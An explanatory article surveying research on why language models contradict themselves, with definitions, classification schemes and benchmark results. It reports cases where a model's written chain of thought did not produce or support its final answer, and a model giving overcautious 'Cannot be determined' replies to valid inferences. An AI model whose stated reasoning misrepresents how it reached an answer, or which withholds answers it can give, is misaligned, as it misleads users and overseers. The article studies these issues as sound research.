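# Why deep learning models reason inconsistently: the causes and how they are classified

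## What inconsistent reasoning is

Deep learning models are computer programs made of many layers of simple numerical units. The units' behavior is set by training on examples rather than by rules that a programmer wrote. The best known are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer difficult questions in many fields, but they also contradict themselves, sometimes on easy questions. Researchers call this inconsistent reasoning. People can detect it by comparing a model's answers with each other, rather than with the facts as they would for an ordinary error.

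In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered No in 198 of 200 attempts, which is correct because the river is north of the equator and the salt flat is south of it. They also asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, and the model answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. The two answers cannot both be true, because one of the places lies further south than the other.

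An examiner who asked only the river question would record 99% accuracy and miss the inconsistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) found a similar gap on a larger scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of 350 logic questions correctly, but it got a question and all four of its logical reformulations right in only 60.3% of cases.

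Adding the reversed questions to the exam helps, but the average score still doesn't show how the errors are distributed across pairs. Suppose two models each answer 100 reversed pairs (200 questions) and get 150 questions right, a score of 75%. One model makes its 50 errors in 25 pairs, getting both questions backwards each time, so it never contradicts itself. The other makes one error in each of 50 pairs and contradicts itself in all 50. In general, if a model's accuracy *a* on such pairs is at least one half, the share of pairs in which it contradicts itself can range from 0 to 2(1 − *a*).

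### Correctness and consistency

Logical consistency is the property that a model's answers to related questions can all be true together, whether or not they are in fact true. Correctness is agreement with the facts. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, drew the line in much the same place. They call a prediction incorrect when it disagrees with the known truth, and predictions inconsistent when they break a known rule. The geography questions allow three combinations:

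| | Is the river south of the salt flat? | Is the salt flat south of the river? | Correct answers | Can both answers be true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and consistent | No | Yes | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Wrong but consistent | Yes | No | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Partly right and inconsistent | No | No | 1 of 2 | No |

The contradictory answers are more accurate than the coherent but mistaken ones, so accuracy can rise while consistency falls. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case of coherent error, an imagined world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre. These claims don't contradict each other, but they are useless as a description of the Earth. With open-ended questions, a model can also be wrong every time and still be inconsistent, for example by naming London as the capital of France when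 asked one way and Rome when asked another.

True statements never contradict one another, so when a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built a testing method on this fact in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The method finds mistakes without an answer key, so it can be used on chess evaluations, forecasts and legal judgments, but a contradiction does not show which answer is wrong. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports, across 16 models and six benchmarks, that answers that shift little under neutral changes to the prompt are more often correct.

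Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradict each other. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, count agreement with a knowledge base as part of logical consistency, so their definition partly includes correctness. The 60.3% that Gu and Chen report also partly reflects correctness, since a model that gave coherent but wrong answers to all five versions of a question would fail their test. The narrower definition, which excludes correctness, is better for studying causes because a gap in a model's knowledge can explain a wrong answer without explaining why the model contradicts itself.

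### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, gives a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to an input *x*, written p_θ(*y* | *x*), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the text before it. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

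Sampling means picking the next token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance of being picked.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Later forward passes take this text as input, so it can influence the answer, but the answer doesn't have to follow from it.

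Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts it for particular uses. One kind, supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of a chosen answer to each example input. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more probable.

### Three forms of inconsistency

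Cross-question inconsistency means that a model's answers to two or more related questions cannot all be true. The geography pair is one example. Lin and colleagues give another, in which a model is asked about three points on a line. It places A to the left of B and B to the left of C, but then places C between A and B.

Run-to-run variation means that a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs. For example, Gemini answered "No" to the salt-flat question in 126 of 200 attempts. Researchers look for this form by repeating one prompt, and for cross-question inconsistency by varying the prompt. Novikova and colleagues warn that repeated sampling at a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, because it makes the model produce tokens it would not normally produce.

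A common remedy for run-to-run variation is to sample several answers and keep the most frequent. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this method by its usual name, Self-Consistency. The name can be confusing because Lin and colleagues use the same word for an absence of contradictions. Voting would not fix the contradiction in the geography pair, because No is the majority answer to both questions and extra samples only make that result more likely. If the model had answered the salt-flat question No in 80 attempts and Yes in the other 120, voting would have chosen Yes and removed the contradiction.

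The remaining form, reasoning-answer mismatch, can occur within a single response. It occurs when the written reasoning does not support the final answer or did not produce it. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) gives a clear example using logical operators, which are rules that combine two true-or-false values into one. Some of the operators had invented names, such as "BLIF", which gives True only when its first value is true and its second is false. The prompt defined the operator and asked for the result of a chain of operations. On chains of seven operations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers, and in all 31 cases every written step was correct. In a separate batch of seven-operation problems, it made 34 errors, each time computing "True" in its last step and then answering "False".

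A mismatch can also occur when the answer is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in a written step but still reach the right result without writing a correction. Some of the computation that produced such an answer must have happened outside the written steps.

One episode can show more than one form of inconsistency. In the geography case, Gemini justified answering No to the river question by noting that the two places lie in different hemispheres, and No to the salt-flat question by arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either explanation might seem plausible on its own. Arcuschin and colleagues interpret such switches as evidence that the written reasoning did not produce the answers, though they acknowledge that rewording a question may also change which facts a model recalls.

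### Logical relations between questions

A test for cross-question inconsistency needs questions whose answers constrain one another. The table lists six relations that recur in such tests. In it, *p*, *q* and *r* stand for statements, ¬*p* means "not *p*", and *p* → *q* means "if *p*, then *q*".

| Relation | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | *p* and ¬*p* have opposite truth values | "Is an albatross an organism?" Yes. "Is an albatross not an organism?" Yes. |
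| Implication | If *p* → *q* holds and *p* is true, *q* is true | All iron is metal. "Is this material iron?" Yes. "Is this material metal?" No. |
| Contraposition | *p* → *q* is equivalent to ¬*q* → ¬*p* | "Does rain always make the ground wet?" Yes. "If the ground is not wet, can we conclude that it is not raining?" No. |
| Transitivity | If *p* → *q* and *q* → *r* hold, so does *p* → *r* | "Is a sparrow a bird?" Yes. "Does a bird have feet?" Yes. "Does a sparrow have feet?" No. |
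| Symmetry | Swapping the two items leaves the answer the same | "Does 'the door is open' contradict 'the door is shut'?" Yes. With the two sentences swapped: No. |
| Paraphrase | Questions with the same meaning get the same answer | "Is it true that cats are mammals?" Yes. "Is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?" No. |

Two of these examples are real model outputs. The albatross answers, which Cheng and colleagues cite in their survey, came from Meta's Llama 2 70B. The sparrow answers, which the survey uses to illustrate transitivity, came from a question-answering model called Macaw. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) points out that the model's two Yes answers affirm "a sparrow is a bird" and "a bird has feet", but its No answer is incompatible with them. This makes it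 hard to say what the model's "true" belief about sparrows is.

Much of the early work on these relations used natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). Contradiction is symmetric, but entailment is not. For example, "a dog is running" entails "an animal is running", but not the reverse. Li and colleagues also tested a form of transitivity over three sentences: if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. One model of the time broke this rule on "John is on a train to Berlin", "John is traveling to Berlin" and "John is having lunch in Berlin". Another, built on Google's BERT, scored about 90% on a standard NLI test but broke the rule in about 46% of the triples where it applied.

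Other tests cover more relations. Comparisons such as "south of" and "bigger than" are asymmetric, so swapping the two items must change a Yes to a No. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) includes mutual exclusivity, which means that a model may not accept two incompatible statements about the same thing, such as that a city is in France and that it is in Japan.

Breaking a rule proves an error only if the rule has no exceptions. Someone who agrees that birds fly and that penguins are birds may still answer, correctly, that penguins do not fly, because "birds fly" is a loose generalisation. Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules that always hold, so any violation of those rules is a mistake, but they miss some mistakes that looser rules would catch. For a similar reason, Arcuschin and colleagues discarded pairs of comparison questions if giving the same answer to both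 could be defensible.

### A general definition

All these relations fit one formula. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write R for a relation between inputs and S for a relation between outputs. A model is consistent if, whenever its inputs stand in relation R, its outputs stand in relation S. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ and outputs y₁, …, yₙ, they define a consistency function φ:

φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) = 1[R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1

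The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. An if-then statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. So φ is −1 when the inputs are related as R requires but the outputs are not related as S requires. In every other case φ is 0, so unrelated questions never count against a model.

Paraphrase is an invariance, meaning that the answer should stay the same when the input changes. If *f* is the model and *g* is the rewording, then *f*(*g*(x)) should equal *f*(x). For example, let x₁ be "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and x₂ be "Is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?". R holds because x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, and S requires that y₁ = y₂. The answers Yes and Yes satisfy S, so φ = 1 − 1 = 0. Yes and No violate S, so φ = 0 − 1 = −1. No and No also give φ = 0, although both answers are wrong.

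Negation is an equivariance, meaning that a change in the input should produce a matching change in the answer. The requirement is *f*(*g*(x)) = *g*′(*f*(x)), where *g* now inserts "not" into the question and *g*′ exchanges Yes and No. Let x₁ be "Is the ground wet?" and x₂ be "Is the ground not wet?", asked about the same situation. S requires y₂ = *g*′(y₁). The answers Yes and No satisfy this, giving φ = 0, while Yes and Yes violate it, giving φ = −1. If the exam also allows "Cannot be determined", *g*′ leaves that answer unchanged, as Gu and Chen do in their benchmark, because anyone who cannot tell whether the ground is wet also cannot tell whether it is not wet.

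The answers can also be probabilities instead of Yes or No. Fluri and colleagues, who had stated the same if-then form in 2023, use the example of a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. To be consistent, the forecaster must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Here S is an inequality between the two probabilities.

Since sampled answers vary, Pres and colleagues average φ over a model's possible outputs. For the geography pair, R is the relation that one question reverses the other, and S is the requirement that the answers be opposite. Suppose every attempt that did not end in No ended in Yes. Two separately sampled answers then match, and so contradict each other, with probability 0.99 × 0.63 + 0.01 × 0.37, or about 0.63. The average score is therefore about −0.63, compared with 0 for a perfectly consistent model.

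A model could also get a perfect score by replying "Cannot be determined" to every question. It would pass both the paraphrase test and the negation test without giving its users any useful information. Pres and colleagues want developers to train models on φ because they blame many contradictions on training that scores each answer separately. To avoid overcautious models, however, they recommend using φ only in combination with objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or with limits on how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour.

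## Schemes for classifying the causes

A consistency score shows that a model has contradicted itself, but not why. Two models might both answer Yes to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to "Is Y bigger than X?" for different reasons. One may have seen far more Yes answers than No answers in training, while the other may misread the order of the names. More balanced training data might reduce the first model's bias toward Yes, but it would not necessarily teach the second to read the order correctly.

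Some researchers sort inconsistencies by cause. Others sort them by the kind of reasoning that fails or by the test that exposes the failure, which is easier because it requires only the model's answers.

### Arakelyan's three sources

In the doctoral thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (University of Copenhagen, 2024), Arakelyan names three sources of inconsistency: internal procedures, data imbalances and task complexity.

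Internal procedures are the computations between a model's input and its output. Arakelyan is mainly concerned that they can follow surface patterns instead of meaning. For example, a model that classifies film reviews might treat "brilliant" as praise even in "hardly brilliant". He adds that models often lack an internal check for contradictions. He also includes sensitivity to tiny disturbances. A change to an image that no person would notice can shift a model's internal representation enough to change its answer.

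Data imbalances occur when some labels, topics or relationships are much more common in the training data than others. If most examples carry one label, a model can score well by favouring that label, and it learns less about when the others apply. Arakelyan treats a language with almost no data, such as Armenian, as an extreme case.

Task complexity covers the number of reasoning steps, nested dependencies, ambiguity and new combinations of familiar parts. In a long problem, an early mistake can carry over into later steps. Arakelyan relates these demands to a model's "effective capacity", what it can learn in practice with a given training method, which may be less than its design allows.

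Arakelyan then places seven papers, six of them chapters of the thesis, in a grid. Each source of inconsistency has separate columns for methods, datasets and analysis frameworks (ways of measuring or examining a model's reasoning). A study of reworded NLI sentences has a tick in all three columns under internal procedures. Datasets are the least common contribution, with 3 of the 16 ticks. The grid shows what each paper contributes and is not based on diagnoses of individual errors.

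His terms are also broad. He defines reasoning as the learned transformations that lead from input to output, so image classifiers count as reasoning systems. His "inconsistencies" include contradictory answers, wrong conclusions in particular contexts, and failures to transfer a skill to a similar task. Some of his evidence therefore shows ordinary errors rather than self-contradiction.

### Ben-Zeev's rational errors

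Arakelyan draws part of his account from the psychologist Talia Ben-Zeev, who published a taxonomy of students' mathematical mistakes in 1998. She called many of them rational errors because the students were following a faulty rule. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) gives an example from subtraction. A student who has not learned to borrow works out 23 − 7 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, 3 from 7, and writes 24.

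Ben-Zeev divided the causes into two groups. Inductive failures occur when someone extends a rule beyond the cases where it works. She called this syntactic induction when the new problem only looks like the old ones, and semantic induction when the error comes from a misleading analogy or a misunderstood concept. Critic-related failures occur when the check that should catch a contradiction is missing, weak or suppressed. The subtraction example can involve both kinds of failure. The student applies "take the smaller from the larger" where it doesn't work, and then fails to notice that 23 minus 7 cannot be more than 23.

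A language model that answers two questions in separate conversations cannot check the answers against each other, because neither is part of the input when it produces the other. Within a single response, the model can check its answer against its earlier text, but this check may be weak. Claude Sonnet 4 computed "True" in its last written step, then answered "False" and did not correct the mismatch, even though both values were in its context. A missing check explains why a contradiction remains, but not why the model produced the wrong answer.

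Over-extended rules could be that explanation, and Williamson and colleagues looked for them in five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each maths question a model got wrong, they found a question with a similar grammatical structure that it had got right. They had a language model rewrite the failed question in that form, keeping its meaning, and then gave the new version to the model that had failed. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Mistral-7B got 151 of its failed questions right after the rewriting, which raised its accuracy from 48.3% to 59.7%. Across the five models, between 13% and 32% of the failed GSM8K questions were answered correctly after rewriting.

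These results show that the wording affected the answers. They are weaker evidence that the models had misapplied a familiar method, because Williamson and colleagues scored only the final answers and did not examine the working. They also rewrote only failed questions, so accuracy could not fall. Rewording the questions that the models had answered correctly would have shown how many answers became wrong when the wording changed. Some of the gain may also have come from rewording that made the problems simpler. One rewrite replaced a story about a day at the beach with a direct statement that a sandcastle has four levels.

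### Sorting by the failure

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies each failure by both the type of reasoning involved and the type of failure. The reasoning can be informal (everyday and social judgment), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (dealing with the physical world). Fundamental failures come from the design of language models and affect many tasks, application-specific limitations affect particular fields, and robustness failures occur when a small change to a question changes how well the model does.

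Most inconsistency belongs under robustness, but a failure can belong to more than one of the three types because they are defined by different criteria. Fundamental failures are defined by their cause and how far their effects spread, application-specific limitations only by how far their effects spread, and robustness failures by what an observer sees. Song and colleagues therefore give some failures two labels. They classify a model's differing answers to logically equivalent questions, phrased differently, as both a fundamental failure and a robustness failure. They classify contradictory moral judgments after a slight rewording as both an application-specific limitation and a robustness failure.

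Song and colleagues discuss causes separately from this grid and trace biases in models' judgments to three sources. First, models pick up human biases from their training text. Second, they process text in one direction, so each token can draw only on what came before it, and this can make the order of information matter regardless of the training data. Third, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, can amplify the raters' biases.

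Novikova and colleagues classify inconsistencies by the rule the model breaks. Logical consistency covers relations such as negation, symmetry and transitivity, while informal consistency covers looser expectations, such as applying the same moral values in similar situations. These categories help researchers design tests, but a model could break any of these rules for several reasons.

### Asking for the correct and the incorrect answers

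In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) distinguish three kinds of inconsistency. In randomness inconsistency, the same prompt gets different responses because of random sampling, rounding errors and similar effects. In paraphrase inconsistency, a rewording with the same meaning changes the probabilities of the next tokens and so can change the answer. In prompt-reverse inconsistency, a model is given a question with several possible answers, and its list of the correct ones contradicts its list of the incorrect ones. Randomness inconsistency is a form of run-to-run variation and is named after its cause. The other two are forms of cross-question inconsistency and are named after the change to the prompt.

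Ahn and Yin asked GPT-4 for the largest whole number *n* for which 101 × *n*² is at most 10,000. The options were A) 7, B) 8, C) 9, D) 10 and E) 11. The right answer is C, because 101 × 9² is 8,181 and 101 × 10² is 10,100. GPT-4 chose C when asked for the correct answers and C, D and E when asked for the incorrect ones, so it included C in both lists and omitted A and B from both.

To score such cases, let *D* be the set of options that the model calls correct and *I* the set that it implies are correct by leaving them off the incorrect list. The score is one minus the overlap between the two sets, which Ahn and Yin measure with a standard formula called F1:

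score = 1 − 2|*D* ∩ *I*| / (|*D*| + |*I*|)

Here |*D*| is the number of options in *D*, and *D* ∩ *I* contains the options in both sets. In the example, *D* is {C} and *I* is {A, B}. They have no options in common, so the score is 1, the worst possible. If GPT-4 had listed A, D and E as incorrect, *I* would have been {B, C} and the score would have been 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Listing A, B, D and E would have given a score of 0.

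Ahn and Yin tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on about 9,000 problems, from high-school mathematics to equations in scientific papers. With the scores multiplied by 100, GPT-4 had the lowest average, 40.0. The open models ranged from 60.2 for Qwen 2.5 to 79.6 for the smaller of two Llama models. Over five runs, each model's score on each set of problems had a standard deviation below 0.8 points. Ahn and Yin take this as a sign that the problem is systematic, but an average over a thousand or more questions would be steady even if the individual answers varied at random. A better control would be to ask for the correct answers twice and score those two lists against each other.

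Some evidence suggests that the models misread negation. Models with higher scores also made more errors on a separate test of negation. The correlation was 0.67, but with only six models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Ahn and Yin also added a sentence reminding GPT-4 that incorrect options are the ones that differ from the correct ones. This lowered its score on the high-school problems, as did showing it the reasoning behind each option.

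The gap between GPT-4 and the open models is harder to interpret. Ahn and Yin found that the open models often gave no valid answer. A model that leaves both lists empty gets the worst possible score, because it has listed no option as correct while implying, by listing none as incorrect, that all of them are. Part of the gap may therefore reflect trouble following instructions rather than inconsistent reasoning.

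### Overlaps between the three sources

Ford, Gillard and Pugh (2019) state in *Creating a Taxonomy of Mathematical Errors for Undergraduate Mathematics* that a successful classification should be exhaustive, so that every case has a class, and mutually exclusive, so that no case has more than one.

Arakelyan's classes overlap. Suppose most hypotheses containing "not" in an NLI training set are labeled "contradiction". A model may learn the shortcut of answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not". If someone then swaps the premise and the hypothesis, "not" moves to the premise and the answer may change, even though contradiction is symmetric. This failure belongs in both classes because the imbalance is in the data and the model applies the shortcut through its internal procedures. Arakelyan discusses reliance on misleading correlations under both headings.

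One of Arakelyan's remedies, which spans all three, is to train a model on a topic-balanced sample of data with an added training objective that pushes apart examples with different labels. He reports that this made the model's internal representations more distinct, which he argues increased its effective capacity. In his grid, he also places the Armenian question-answering dataset under both data imbalances and complex reasoning.

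Task complexity raises a further difficulty because it depends on the model as well as the task. Adding ten numbers may be easy for a model that writes down each subtotal and hard for one that must answer in a single forward pass. Arakelyan acknowledges that theory offers little help in measuring a deep network's effective capacity. If the only evidence that a task exceeds a model's capacity is that the model fails, complexity does not explain the failure. Experimenters can avoid this circularity by choosing a measure of complexity in advance, such as the number of steps that depend on earlier ones.

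Complexity can be hard to separate from other causes. Williamson and colleagues attribute many errors to unfamiliar wording, and found that all five models tended to fail on the GSM8K questions with higher scores for grammatical complexity. But their score includes a count of the nouns, numbers and verbs in a question. A high score may therefore mean that a problem contains more quantities to keep track of, which would make it harder in any wording.

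These overlaps matter less when choosing a remedy. A developer can rebalance the data, change how the model processes its input or break a task into smaller steps without deciding which of the three was the "real" cause. The overlaps are a bigger problem for researchers who want to estimate how much of a model's inconsistency each cause explains, because the shares of overlapping causes do not add up to a meaningful total.

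### Causes outside the scheme

The scheme is also incomplete because it omits random sampling. When a program samples each token, the network can compute the same probabilities on every run and still produce different answers. This variation arises after the network's computation, so it is not an internal procedure, and it can occur even when the data are balanced and the question is easy. However, sampling matters only if the model gives more than one answer a substantial probability, and something else must explain why it does.

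The training objective is another omission. Song and colleagues report that some researchers blame reasoning failures on next-token prediction, which rewards likely continuations of a text instead of careful reasoning. Pres and colleagues instead blame training that scores each answer separately. Even if a training set contained every comparison in both directions, with as many Yes answers as No answers, this objective would still not penalize contradictions. A model that learned every example perfectly would be consistent on those examples anyway, so the missing penalty matters most for examples the model gets wrong and for questions outside the training data.

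Adding randomness at inference and separate training on each example brings the list to five causes, but it still falls short of a full theory. *Repair Theory*, a work on students' arithmetic errors, requires a theory of the faulty rules behind such errors to generate all the known or expected rules for a skill, and no others. None of the schemes for language models can yet predict in this way which questions a model will answer inconsistently.

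### Symptoms, mechanisms and origins

Much of the overlap arises because the schemes mix three levels of description: symptoms, mechanisms and origins. A symptom is visible in the model's answers, such as a Yes to both a question and its reverse. A mechanism is the computation inside the trained model that produces the symptom, such as a shortcut based on the word "not". An origin is the feature of training that caused the mechanism, such as unbalanced labels or an objective that doesn't penalize contradictions. The failure in the NLI example can be described at all three levels.

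Two of the five causes do not fit neatly into these levels. Task complexity is a condition under which a mechanism fails, and randomness at inference belongs to the step that selects an answer from the model's probabilities.

In GPT-4's answers about 101 × *n*², the symptom is that C appears on both lists. Misreading "incorrect" is a possible mechanism, and Ahn and Yin's reminder gives it some support. The origin could be a shortage of training questions that ask for wrong answers, or a training objective that never compares the two lists. Ahn and Yin did not test either possibility, because they did not change how any model was trained.

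A model's answers alone rarely show why it reasoned inconsistently. Ford and colleagues faced the same problem with students, because a marker usually cannot tell from a written solution why someone went wrong. They link an impossible result, such as a negative area, to several types of human error. They therefore classified the visible mistakes rather than their causes. This works for giving feedback but is less useful for repairing a model. Novikova and colleagues argue that most current methods for improving consistency treat symptoms rather than fundamental causes. For example, a developer can fine-tune a model until it gives matching answers to a set of paraphrases without finding out why the answers differed.

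The table lists the five causes with their typical signs. Several causes can produce the same sign, so the last column gives the kind of evidence that would support each cause.

| Cause | Level | Typical sign | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal procedures | Mechanism | The answer changes with the wording or order of a question, although the meaning stays the same | Altering a specific computation inside the model removes or creates the contradiction |
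| Data imbalances | Origin | Errors cluster on rare labels, topics or languages, or lean towards the most common label | A model trained on rebalanced data, with everything else unchanged, contradicts itself less |
| Task complexity | Condition | Contradictions become more common as steps or levels of nesting increase | Inconsistency rises when only the number of steps changes, with topic and wording held fixed |
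| Randomness at inference | Answer selection | The identical question gets different answers on different runs | Contradictions disappear when the most frequent answers to each question are compared |
| Separate training on each example | Origin | Related answers clash even when the training data are balanced | Of two models trained on the same data, the one with an added penalty for contradictions is more consistent on new questions |

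## Metrics and datasets for measuring inconsistency

Researchers need a reliable count of a model's contradictions before they can test any of these five causes. This count is hard to get because a badly written question can make a model appear to contradict itself when it hasn't, and two reasonable scoring rules can give very different results for the same answers.

### How researchers build a consistency test

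A test starts with a base question. In one example from CRTBench, Gu and Chen's benchmark, the model is told that the ground is wet whenever it rains and that it is raining, then asked whether the ground is wet. The correct answer is Yes.

The designer next applies transformations whose effect on the answer is known in advance. The answer should stay Yes when the designer replaces the first premise with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", or rephrases the question as a double negation, "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?" The answer should change to No when the question becomes "Is the ground not wet?"

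Someone then has to check that each new version means what the designer intended. Gu and Chen did this by hand, reviewing every base question before adding variants and auditing the families afterwards. They did not measure how often independent reviewers would agree.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, automate more of the work. They store each problem in both English and first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A program rewrites the formula with one of 20 rules that preserve its meaning, and a language model translates only the changed statement back into English. Their software, which Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) describe separately, uses a theorem prover to check that the rewriting rules preserve meaning and a second language model to check the translations. The prover can't confirm that the original and rewritten English sentences are equivalent.

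The last part is a scoring rule. It can compare the answers with an answer key, or only with each other.

### CRTBench

CRTBench has 350 question families, each with a base question and four reformulations, for 1,750 questions. There are 50 families in each of seven categories: propositional logic, syllogisms, De Morgan's laws, quantifiers ("all" and "some"), multi-step inference, nested negation and conditional fallacies. One conditional fallacy is concluding that an animal is a dog because it is a mammal and all dogs are mammals.

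Every family includes a double negation and a negation flip, which usually reverses the answer. Gu and Chen vary the other two reformulations, using a contrapositive in 290 families, the passive voice in 300, a quantifier rewrite in 60 and De Morgan's laws in 50. A quantifier rewrite might turn "all birds have feathers" into "no bird lacks feathers", and De Morgan's laws turn "not both" into "at least one is not".

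Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026 and set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it. The models had to answer Yes, No or "Cannot be determined". In the table, "high effort" means a setting that makes a model reason longer before it answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Base accuracy | Five independent answers | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive voice | Quantifier rewrite |
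|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 94.6 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 69.2 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 93.3 |
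| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 93.2 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 90.0 |

Base accuracy covers only the base questions, while family consistency requires all five answers in a family to be correct. The score for each transformation requires correct answers to both the base question and that reformulation. On De Morgan's laws, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% and every other model scored 100%.

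The "five independent answers" column is base accuracy raised to the fifth power. It shows what family consistency would be if the reformulations were no harder than the base questions and errors were independent. For GPT-5.4-mini this is 0.989⁵, or 94.6%. Its actual score was 60.3%, so the reformulations must have been harder for it. The model failed most often on contrapositives, in about 80 of the 290 families that had one, and it was inconsistent on 139 families in all. Rewording in the passive voice made almost no difference.

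GPT-5.4 at its default setting also falls below the independent figure, but the other five rows are above it. Those models' errors cluster in the same families, so fewer families are affected. Gu and Chen stress that every model's family consistency is lower than its base accuracy, but some gap is likely in any test that requires five correct answers instead of one.

High effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 was inconsistent on 47 families at both the default and high effort settings, but at high effort the number involving nested negation fell from 25 to 3 and the number involving quantifiers rose from 4 to 40. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning added 1.4 points for GPT-5.4-mini, much less than high effort did, and nothing for GPT-5.4.

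The quantifier failures all came from the reply "Cannot be determined". GPT-5.4 gave it to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions at high effort, compared with 5 at the default setting, and all of these replies were wrong according to the answer key. Its accuracy on quantifier questions fell from 98.0% to 52.4%. Without the quantifier families, high effort raises its family consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%.

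Gu and Chen interpret this as excessive caution about valid inferences, but the answer key could also be wrong. In ordinary speech, "all the guests are vegetarian" suggests that there are guests. In modern logic, the statement is also true if nobody came, so "some guests are vegetarian" doesn't follow from it. A careful reasoner might therefore say that the answer cannot be determined. Gu and Chen print example families from three other categories but none from this one, so a reader can't tell whether any of the 119 answers were defensible.

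### Scoring without an answer key

Because family consistency depends on an answer key, it also penalizes coherent but wrong answers. Comparing a model's answers only with each other avoids this problem. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose correct output is unknown. Zhou and colleagues applied it to 3,091 pairs of logically equivalent problems and reported the share of pairs in which a model's two answers differed. That share ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, although the two models were almost equally accurate on the original problems.

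Zhou and colleagues also had an answer key, so the two scoring rules can be compared on the same data. GPT-5.2 answered both versions correctly in 56.8% of pairs and gave different answers in 26.8%. That leaves 16.4% in which it gave the same wrong answer twice. A rule like CRTBench's would count 43.2% of the pairs as failures, although the model's two answers agreed in more than a third of those.

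The two benchmarks also give different impressions of how much wording matters. In CRTBench, most models handled the passive voice easily. Zhou and colleagues found that renaming terms, such as replacing "social media application" with "property P", changed the answer in 33.1% of pairs, while reordering or otherwise restructuring the premises changed it in only 16.3%. Renaming leaves the logic intact but removes the words' familiar meanings, which the models may have relied on.

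*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) separates consistency from correctness by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. Consistency on this test did not improve with model size alone but improved after extra pretraining on code and mathematics.

Each of these scores should be compared with the score that independent errors would produce. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* presents ConsistencyBench, a set of 1,904 questions in 493 related groups. The best of its 18 models, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the groups. The groups average 3.86 questions, so if a group passes only when every answer is right, independent errors would give a consistency score of about 0.83^3.86, or 49%. Such errors would therefore produce almost the whole gap between GPT-4.1's accuracy and its consistency,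 which is not true of GPT-5.4-mini's gap on CRTBench. The newest models in the two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from the first half of 2026, and neither benchmark has published scores for their successors.

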